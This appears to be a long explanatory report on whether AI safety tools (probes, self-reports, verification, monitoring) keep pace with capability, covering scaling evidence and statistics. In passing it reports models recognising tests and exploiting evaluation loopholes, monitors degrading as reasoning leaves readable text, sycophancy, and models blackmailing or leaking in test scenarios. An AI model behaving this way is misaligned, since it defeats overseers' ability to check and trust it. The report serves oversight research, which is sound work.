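# Do interpretability, self-report, verification and monitorability keep pace with AI capability?

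## What does it mean for a safety tool to keep pace with capability?

A safety tool is any method for understanding, checking or overseeing an AI model. Some tools examine the model's internal computation, and some track what the model does. Others rely on its answers to questions about itself, or on a mathematical proof that a system behaves as required. Developers and governments use these tools when deciding whether a model is fit for release and when something goes wrong in use.

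AI models keep getting more capable. General capability is what a model's scores across many unrelated tests have in common, and researchers often summarize it as a single number. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising quickly and getting harder to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that capability progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems. "Outpaced" can mean more than one thing, and telling the meanings apart takes some background on how these systems work.

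### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text and predicts, at each point, which word or word fragment comes next. The training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more probable. The average error that remains is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. The network learns about subjects such as grammar and chemistry because this helps it predict text, and it stores what it learns in a form that no engineer chose, so people need special tools to look inside.

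A pretrained model only continues text until post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs the model's code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, credits post-training with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that capability gains increasingly come from post-training, although spending more computing power on pretraining still helps.

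A model's activations and its chain of thought both matter a great deal for oversight. Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes an input. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with each input, so they carry traces of what the model is doing with it. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that many models write before their answer. Anyone can read it because it is in ordinary language, but nothing guarantees that it covers all the computation behind the answer. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists both among four "oversight surfaces", along with the model's actions in the outside world and its messages to other AI systems.

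### Four properties

Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computation. One simple tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property from the model's activations, such as whether the model represents a statement as true or false. More ambitious work tries to trace which internal features led to a given answer.

A self-report is a model's statement about its own knowledge, behaviour or internal state. Stated confidence is the easiest kind to check. If a model gives 80% confidence on a hundred questions and gets about eighty right, it is well calibrated. Statements about internal states are harder to check, since a model trained on human writing can produce a plausible account of its reasons that isn't based on its internal state. Researchers use the word introspection only for reports that depend on the model's internal state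 and that nobody could have inferred from the prompt alone.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Testing a sorting program on a thousand lists shows that it works on those lists, whereas a proof covers every list. But the proof guarantees only what the specification requires. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program can satisfy it by returning an empty list every time. In AI, formal verification can be applied to two quite different targets, the neural network itself and the software that a neural network writes.

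Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its actions, outputs and reasoning text. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the observer should be able to tell whether the system is working as intended, and gives the purpose as detecting mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies in time to step in. The observer is often another AI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to use one frontier AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) to monitor another.

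### The model, the tool and the load

Asking whether oversight is keeping up can mean asking any of three questions. One is whether the models under study are becoming easier or harder to read. Another is whether the tools are improving. The third is whether the amount and difficulty of what people have to check is growing faster than any improvement in the models' readability or the tools. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can point in opposite directions.

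Suppose a company's AI agents take 1,000 faulty actions in a year and its checker misses 20% of them, so 200 get through. The next year, the company has a better checker that misses only 10%, but it also runs far more agents, which take 10,000 faulty actions. Now 1,000 get through, five times as many as before, even though the miss rate halved. To hold the number at 200, the miss rate would have had to fall to 2%.

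Now add one more invented fact. Suppose the old checker, applied to the new agents, would have missed 30% of their faults, because their reasoning is harder to follow. All three changes are then visible in the arithmetic:

| Change | Faulty actions | Miss rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Ten times as many faulty actions | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Agents become harder to read | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 |
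| Better checker | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

A report that detection had risen from 80% to 90% would be accurate, but it would not show that the agents had become harder to read, or the much larger effect of volume.

A miss rate, then, describes how a particular tool performs on a particular model. When developers use their newest model both as the monitor and as the model being monitored, both change with every release, and developers cannot tell from the miss rate alone which change affected it. To find out, someone has to keep one fixed, by running an old monitor on the new model or a new monitor on the old one.

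OpenAI and Anthropic recently disagreed about whether monitoring can keep pace with stronger pretraining. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories limit how far they lower pretraining loss until they can monitor and understand their models well enough. One worry was that models with stronger pretraining may do more of their reasoning outside the chain of thought, where monitors can't read it. OpenAI had found that its models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as loss falls. Anthropic's Kaplan accepted this point, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. But he replied that the monitors are models too, and stronger pretraining can also improve them. Both could be right, in which case whether people catch more or fewer problems depends on which effect is larger.

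The load gets less attention than it deserves, perhaps because it is not a property of any model. It doesn't have to grow, since a new model that does ten times the work and errs a tenth as often produces the same number of faults. But people are handing more work to AI, including work on AI itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI performs, together with how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. Tracking both is one way to compare the load with the tools. The load also depends on how difficult the work is to check. A reviewer can check a five-line correction in a minute but may not have time to check a week's worth of unfamiliar code. In another example of rising difficulty, Bengio and colleagues found that reliable safety testing before release has become harder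 because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation.

### Bigger models and newer models

"More capable" also has two meanings that studies of safety tools often conflate. It can mean larger in scale, which is the size of a model or of its training in parameters, data or computing operations. A developer can train the same kind of model at several sizes, on the same data and by the same method, so that researchers can measure how some property changes when only scale varies. "More capable" can also mean a newer model generation. A new release may differ from the last in its data, architecture and post-training, and it may not be bigger.

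The figures that Kaplan released in December 2026 show how far apart these can be. They pair pretraining loss with a capability score, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 reproduces the values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
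| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Losses can be compared only within one company, since each company measures loss on its own data. Three Claude releases in a row had practically the same loss, yet capability rose ten points across them. OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, again with practically no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning explains the difference. This fits with *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which post-training has taught to reason at length before they answer.

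Kaplan concluded that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in the capabilities of Anthropic's models in recent years. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train. That figure is the threshold at which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act begin to treat a model as a frontier model. Outsiders had generally guessed that the models took more. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have exceeded it. Kaplan also still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. His claim is that the size of a single training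 run has become a poor guide to the capabilities of the resulting model.

Outside the companies, Patel and Han (2026) measured something similar on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on different combinations of publicly known model recipes and public collections of training text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on fairly easy benchmarks. With training compute fixed at 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. So a model can improve a great deal with no increase in computing. Patel and Han warn that the balance may differ for large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives one reason it might, which is that some algorithmic improvements do little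 or nothing in small training runs and help only in large ones.

This matters for safety tools because much of the evidence about them comes from curves over model size. A study might find that probes become more accurate as a model family grows from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. That would show the effect of adding parameters, but it couldn't be used to predict probe accuracy on the next release if that model had the same number of parameters and twice as much reinforcement learning. Comparing successive releases measures the changes developers ship, but so many things change at once that it is hard to tell which of them caused the result to change.

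Even a fairly clean comparison of model sizes can mislead. Kaplan reported scores from an automated audit for misaligned behaviour on four Claude models post-trained as one batch. Lower scores are better, and they fell as the pretrained models got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Part of this improvement may come from models recognising the audit, since Fable 5.2 also scored highest on evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that a test is under way. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

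### What the answers could be

As models become more capable, any of the four properties might improve even though nobody works on it. Calibration is a plausible candidate, since knowing what one knows is arguably part of being good at answering questions. Researchers look for this pattern with the capabilities correlation, which compares how models rank on a safety measure with how they rank on general capability. A property might instead improve only where people work on it directly, which is the main argument for funding safety research separately. Or it might stay flat, in which case the tool still falls behind if the load grows, as it did in the invented example.

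The property might instead erode. For a report published in May 2026, AISI interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty distinct ways current oversight could degrade. It concluded that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems but depend on features that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game evaluations. Developers don't routinely track many of these features, so some of the loss could go unnoticed. By December, AISI had measurements from its own testing of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

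The answer may differ among the four properties, and a single property can improve in one respect while worsening in another. Monitoring might become less effective as the monitored model's reasoning moves out of readable text, but also improve without extra effort as stronger models take over as monitors.

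## How can one tell whether a safety measure rises with capability?

The usual method is to compute a capabilities correlation, which compares how models rank on safety and on capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out a standard procedure for this. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress, which a company can do without saying anything false if the safety benchmark it cites rises with general capability.

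### From a table of scores to one correlation

The procedure starts with a table B that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Raw scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, since 60% may be excellent on one and poor on another. They therefore rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. For model i and benchmark j:

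z(i, j) = (B(i, j) − mean of column j) / standard deviation of column j

A value of +1 now means one standard deviation better than the average model on that benchmark.

Next comes principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise one could increase the spread simply by making the weights bigger. The best set of weights, w(1) to w(12), is the first principal component, and a model's capability score is its weighted sum:

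C(i) = w(1)·z(i, 1) + w(2)·z(i, 2) + … + w(12)·z(i, 12)

The capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the twelve benchmarks' results for the 26 chat models in the study, and 78.3% for 27 base models, which have had no post-training. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, it would capture little more than a twelfth. The chat models' scores ran from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, about the same as the older Llama-2 70B at 1.21, with roughly a ninth of the parameters. The capability score therefore reflects both model size and generation, and a correlation with it can't show which of the two matters.

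The last step compares the capability score with a safety score, which Ren and colleagues turned round where necessary so that higher always means safer. They ranked the models on each score and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. With n models, no ties, and d(i) for the difference between model i's two ranks, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd(i)² / (n(n² − 1))

The result, called the capabilities correlation, is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues report it as a percentage, so 82.2% means ρ = 0.822.

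To judge what counts as a high correlation, they looked at two American school tests, the SAT and ACT, whose mathematics scores correlate at 81.5%. Their own capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability in that range is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. They call anything below 40% low, a convention with some statistical basis. Two unrelated rankings of n independent models still correlate somewhat by chance, positively or negatively, and the standard deviation of ρ is 1/√(n − 1). For 26 models that is 0.2, so 40% is two standard deviations from zero.

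### Results on the models of 2024

Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to correlate highly with capability. Some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages; used in research on overseeing strong models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
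| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| RuLES, red team | Keeps to rules when a user tries to talk it out of them | 16.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists human-written prompts meant to defeat its refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others in text adventure games | −49.9% |
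| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

A high correlation with capability means that the score will probably rise in more capable models. Whether the property itself rises depends on how well the benchmark captures it, and a low correlation doesn't show that the benchmark is good. The WMDP correlation is negative almost by construction, because the score falls as the model answers more hazardous questions correctly. The sycophancy result is more interesting because it wasn't built into the scoring. The more capable models of 2024 more often told users what they wanted to hear. The correlation also depends on the formula used to score the property. Calibration looks almost identical to accuracy under one common formula and nearly unrelated to it under another.

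These results all come from open models available in mid-2024, when GPT-4o already scored clearly above all of them on capability. The correlations may not hold for the models of late 2026. Ren and colleagues saw signs that such correlations change over time. ANLI, a reasoning test built from examples that fooled earlier systems, may once have measured something separate from capability, but by 2024 it had a capabilities correlation of 81.5%.

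### What a small panel can show

Twenty-six models is a fairly large panel for this kind of research. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show the problems with smaller panels, some of which affect their own results. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of these, R-Judge, models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. In another, AgentHarm, models are given harmful tasks and scored on how much of them they complete.

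Across 18 models, scores for resisting harmful tasks in AgentHarm and recognising harmless records in R-Judge had a correlation of +0.02. Among the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. This looked like a plausible trade-off, because an overcautious model might both refuse more tasks and raise more false alarms.

When only a few models are compared, adding one can nearly remove an apparent trade-off. With seven models, a ρ of −0.64 means that the squared rank differences add up to 92. Suppose an eighth model comes first on both tests. The other seven each move down one place in both rankings, so the sum stays at 92, but the formula's denominator, n(n² − 1), grows from 336 to 504, and ρ becomes −0.10. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of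 at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with the full 18, leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

Links between safety and capability also weakened as more models were tested. R-Judge specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless, had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models, but 0.16 across 20. Someone who looked only at the first nine would have concluded that this kind of judgement comes with capability.

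Wang and colleagues also put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and scored how often they did neither. Across the original 21 models, this safety score had a correlation of −0.44 with capability (95% interval −0.85 to +0.09), so more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 models added later and −0.16 across all 40 (95% interval −0.54 to +0.22). Both intervals include zero, as does the interval for the change between the original and pooled panels, so the data don't settle whether more capable models behave worse or whether the link has weakened.

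With seven models, a correlation of 0.82 is only two standard deviations from what chance would produce on average. A correlation of 0.6 across seven or eight models is therefore very weak evidence that a safety property rises or falls with capability. This is a problem for research on frontier models, where a developer may have only a handful to compare. The four Claude models in Kaplan's figures came out in perfect order of size on the audit for misaligned behaviour, but four unrelated numbers would fall in perfect order, ascending or descending, one time in twelve.

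### Correlation and speed

Even a reliable correlation doesn't measure how fast a safety score improves. Spearman's formula uses only the order of the models, so a rise from 50.1% to 50.2% counts as much as one from 10% to 90%. Ren and colleagues noticed this with MACHIAVELLI, on which the models' scores hardly differed.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. It tests language models as planners for robots. A typical task is to put down a knife when a child is nearby. The model receives a list of possible actions and a formal description of the scene, which includes the child being near the table, but it is not told which actions are dangerous. Putting the knife on the table or in a drawer would achieve the goal, but only the drawer is safe. A program, rather than an AI judge, then checks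 each plan against danger conditions that the model never saw.

The program produces three measures. Feasibility, F, is the share of tasks for which the plan works. Safety, S, is the share for which the plan works and triggers no danger. Safety intention, SI, is the share for which the plan avoids danger whether or not it would work, so it measures safety awareness independently of planning skill. To compute SI, the program sets up the conditions each action needs, carries out the action, and counts the dangers.

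Across 18 open models, from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size was associated with gains of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility, 12.0 in safety and 4.5 in safety intention. Safety intention thus rose at 0.17 times the rate of feasibility, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.34. The rank correlations with size, calculated from the scores that Zhang and colleagues list for each model, are closer together, at about 0.86 for feasibility and 0.58 for safety intention. Both measures count as rising with scale by the 40% convention, but one cannot tell from the 0.58 correlation that safety intention gains less than five points when model size grows tenfold.

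And yet the overall safety score rose substantially. The reason is that a plan has to work before it can count as safe, so S is roughly F multiplied by SI. Across all 23 models in the study, including five proprietary ones, this product accounts for 99% of the variation in S. Two of the Llama models show what follows:

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan works (F) | 0.5% | 52.5% |
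| Plan avoids danger (SI) | 41.4% | 52.0% |
| F × SI | 0.2% | 27.3% |
| Works and is safe (S), as measured | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| Works and is dangerous (F − S) | 0.5% | 30.9% |

The product F × SI is too high for the larger model, but it is close enough to separate the two causes. Better planning alone would have raised it to 21.7%, with awareness still at 41.4%, while better awareness alone would have raised it to only 0.3%, with planning still at 0.5%. Nearly all of the gain in "safety" therefore comes from better planning.

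The last row of the table shows that the share of tasks ending in a workable but dangerous plan rose from 0.5% to 30.9%. The small model was harmless mostly because it could rarely produce a workable plan.

This source of improvement also runs out. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning switched on produced working plans for 99.3% of tasks, and its safety score of 56.3% was almost equal to its awareness. From there, only better awareness can raise the safety score. Awareness clearly can improve, because GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting reached 81.4%, and two Gemini models exceeded 70%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were within the range of the open models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, though the developers disclose too little to say which ones.

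### Other explanations for a trend

Even when a panel is large and the trend is steep, capability may not be the cause, because newer models have often had more or better safety training as well. Ren and colleagues found that, for plainly harmful requests, the correlation between capability and safety was −65.5% among base models and −18.2% among chat models, so post-training had removed most of the relationship. If the most capable models in a panel also have the most careful safety training, a safety score would rise with capability even if capability did nothing to improve it.

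Models from the same developer share data, methods and sometimes parts of their training, so they don't count as independent observations. Eight of the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are sizes of Qwen-1.5, and all 26 come from just eight developers. If only the developers counted as independent, correlations arising by chance would have a standard deviation of 0.38, and a correlation of 40% would be unremarkable. Developers also differ a great deal in safety at the same level of capability. In the blackmail and leaking scenarios, OpenAI's o3-mini had a safety score of 0.99 and DeepSeek-V3 had 0.19, though Wang and colleagues measured them as about equally capable. Within single developers, the correlation between capability and this score ranged from +0.71 across five Anthropic models to −1.00 across four Mistral models. A sensible remedy is to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole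 families instead of individual models, as Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* with 53 models from 31 families.

A constant answer can score well on some metrics. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the proportion of unsafe records, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its F1 is 0.690. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although all five had some ability to tell safe from unsafe. The choice of metric also changes the capability trend. On the same set of answers, the correlation with MMLU is 0.76 for F1 and 0.16 for specificity.

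Incompetence can also look like safety, as it did with the robot plans. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models, has the best score. On InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in its data, the same model gave a valid output for only 116 of 300 items. Its robustness is 12.3% if invalid outputs count as successful attacks and 73.7% if they count as safe. Such scoring choices affect weak models most, so they can create or hide a trend between capability and safety.

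A benchmark may not measure the property it is named after. Desai and colleagues checked whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models similarly, and for safety concepts they often found only weak agreement. One accuracy score from BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other measures of bias. That score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Ren and colleagues had found something similar two years earlier. Scores on the BBQ questions whose text contains the answer had a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, while scores on the ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is that one can't tell, had a correlation of −37.3%. A developer could therefore accurately report that "bias" improves or worsens with capability, depending on which half of the dataset it used. GPQA, a set of graduate-level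 science questions, has a similar problem. Its creators meant it partly for research on oversight, but Wang and colleagues use it to measure capability.

### What a good test needs

To separate the effect of size from the effect of a new release, researchers need a controlled size series, in which the models differ only in scale. The planning study contains a rough approximation. Safety awareness rose by 6.1 points, from 45.9% to 52.0%, between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, which is about fifty times larger. But awareness also varied among the 70-billion-parameter models from Llama versions 3, 3.1 and 3.3, which scored 49.6%, 55.7% and 45.2%. At that fixed size, it rose by 6.1 points from version 3 to 3.1, then fell by 10.5 points from 3.1 to 3.3.

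Researchers also need a capability baseline, with every model taking the same tests under the same conditions, to check how much of a safety score remains once they account for capability. Wang and colleagues did this by predicting each model's safety ranks from its capability rank and correlating what was left over. AgentHarm safety still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks, so the two don't agree only because both track capability. Some agreement was to be expected, since both measure willingness to comply with harmful requests. The baseline consisted of MMLU and GPQA, which are exam-style tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it could easily miss skills that matter for agents, such as using tools.

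Another option is to design a test that depends less on capability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents two tools that would accomplish the same task, one safe and one forbidden, with a clear warning about the harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool then kept returning errors while messages from increasingly senior people pressed the agent to finish. Since both tools supposedly do the job, the choice between them should reflect inclination more than skill. General capability, measured by ratings on the public comparison site LMArena, had a correlation of only about 0.10 with safety. The test doesn't fully separate inclination from skill, because an agent has to gather information before it can use the safe tool but can use the forbidden one immediately. LMArena ratings are also a rather loose measure of capability, with a correlation of 0.621 with Ren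 and colleagues' capability score.

The hardest requirement is ground truth, a way to know the right answer without relying on the model's own account or another model's opinion. Zhang and colleagues had it because they wrote the danger conditions into each task. This let them check their awareness measure against actual outcomes, and in 110,001 pairings of a model with a task they found no workable plan on which the two disagreed. Few safety properties have such ground truth, and Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their study because the area had no well-established benchmarks.

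## Do larger models become easier or harder to interpret?

Whether larger models are easier to interpret depends on how much of the model one wants to explain. As models grow, a single concept, such as whether a statement is true, usually becomes easier to read from the activations, but a full inventory of the model's features becomes harder to make, because larger models need larger inventories for the same accuracy. Nobody seems to have measured under controlled conditions how size affects the difficulty of explaining whole computations, the steps by which a model gets from a question to an answer. All this evidence comes from ordinary models that researchers study after training.

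### Reading a single concept

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or word fragments) and processes them in a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own list of activations, about 900 numbers in a small model and 8,000 in a large one. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w(1)·a(1) + w(2)·a(2) + … + w(d)·a(d) + b

To train a probe for truth, researchers run the model on statements they have labelled true or false, record the activations, and adjust the probe's weights until false statements score higher than true ones. The language model doesn't change. The probe is a weighted sum of activations and can compute little on its own, so if it succeeds on new statements, the model must already separate true from false in a fairly simple way.

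The mass-mean probe needs even less fitting. Its weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes (Li and Kim, 2026, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*). Marks and Tegmark used this probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024) on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They concluded that language models represent truth linearly once the models are large enough, but three sizes are too few to tell how quickly truth becomes easier to read as models grow.

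In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured the rate on 20 base models from five families. Their examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, so a probe can't easily succeed by picking up on vocabulary. For example, they pair the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army with the false statement that he served in the Marine Corps. They define probe error as the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

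With a million labels, the error on truth fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, at 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.056 for the largest, at 72 billion. The seven sizes lie close to a power law, where N is the number of parameters in billions:

E(N) = 0.147·N^(−0.216)

Each doubling of size removes about 14% of the error, and halving the error takes a model about 25 times larger. Larger models also need fewer labels. With D labels, the error is roughly:

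E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B / (B + D·√N)

B is about 3,400 for truth in this family. The second term is the gap between the probe's error and its best possible error. This gap falls to half its starting value at D = B/√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to halve it. The measurements are less smooth than the formula, but the overall effect is large. Reaching an error of 0.15 took about 200,000 labels on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 790 on the largest.

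Wu and Wei repeated this for six tasks in each of the five families. The error fell with model size in all 30 combinations, but at very different rates. In Qwen2.5, doubling the model size removed 25% of the error in recognising harmful requests but 11% in recognising violations of a written content policy. In Gemma-4, it removed only about 3% of the error on policy violations.

Larger models also get larger probes, which calls for some caution, although the additional weights are probably not what lowers the error. The probe behind these figures reads all layers, so it has 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 on the largest. Wu and Wei partly ruled out an effect of probe size by enlarging a simpler probe, which reads a single layer, while keeping the model fixed. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units made practically no difference.

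Some of the gain on truth surely comes from larger models knowing more. A small model may never have learned where Bruce Darnell served, and a probe can't read a fact the model doesn't know. But greater knowledge probably doesn't explain all of the gain. For their sycophancy task, in which an assistant agrees with a user's claim and the probe has to detect whether the claim is false, Wu and Wei kept only facts that a 0.5-billion-parameter model had judged correctly. Lucky guesses must have let some unknown facts through. Still, the error on this task fell by 25% per doubling, faster than on truth.

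Models can also become more readable without growing. The fitted line for Qwen3.5 gives an error on truth of about 0.055 at 9 billion parameters, close to what Wu and Wei measured on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. During the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, the error of the single-layer probe fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released base model. Post-training reduced the error further in OLMo-3, and also reduced it at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. But two post-trained Qwen models with 27 billion parameters had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly worse than the 0.032 that the trend for Qwen3.5 base models predicts. The benefit of post-training may therefore not carry over to newer models, which are the ones people need to monitor.

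Other concepts show a similar trend, with exceptions. Li and Kim trained mass-mean probes for grammaticality on 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained the probes on sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on 67 datasets from a separate benchmark. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for the smallest model and 94.0% for one of the largest, and model size predicted success better than any other factor they examined. The standard for success was fairly low, since a probe only had to beat one trained on shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least five percentage points.

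*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to read which value a prompt has attached to the item the model is asked about. In the Pythia family, accuracy was near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, then jumped to roughly 0.65 to 0.71 at 1 billion and stayed in that range at larger sizes. The Pythia probes always read a middle layer, which could hide some improvement. Wu and Wei found that the best layer for truth was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network, and that choosing a poor layer raised the error considerably.

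A probe can read a concept from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that concept. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this point about probes in general in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. For instance, the activations might reveal that a question is in formal English even if the model would have given the same answer to the same question in slang. To find out whether the model uses a concept, researchers have to shift the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this and could get models to treat some false statements as true. Wu and Wei measured only whether concepts were readable.

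An alarm for harmful requests needs only a reliable correlation, so probes' gains with model size are real improvements for that purpose. They don't show that probes are getting better at explaining a model's answers or exposing its plans. Wu and Wei's examples are all prewritten texts, including the assistant's replies, so the probes detect properties of the text, not whether the model intends to deceive anyone.

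### Neurons and dictionaries of features

Probes detect only the concepts that someone has labeled. To discover what else a model represents, researchers can study what activates each of its individual units, called neurons.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether it is easier for people to predict which images activate a unit in larger image classifiers. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activate a unit, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. The experiment collected over 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen units in nine models. With natural images as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better on models with more parameters, or on models trained on 400 million images instead of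 about 1 million. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

Even the 80% figure overstates how interpretable the models are, because the new images were the most extreme cases available. Performance dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme ones. They used the same method for every model, which is a strength, but the models differed in architecture as well as size. The largest had only 89 million parameters, less than a fifth as many as the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

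Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the question to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They ran the same inputs through two separately trained models and looked for "Rosetta neurons", pairs of neurons across the two models that are each other's closest match. The number of Rosetta neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Their language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, this fiftyfold increase gives about ten times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of the total falls by about four fifths.

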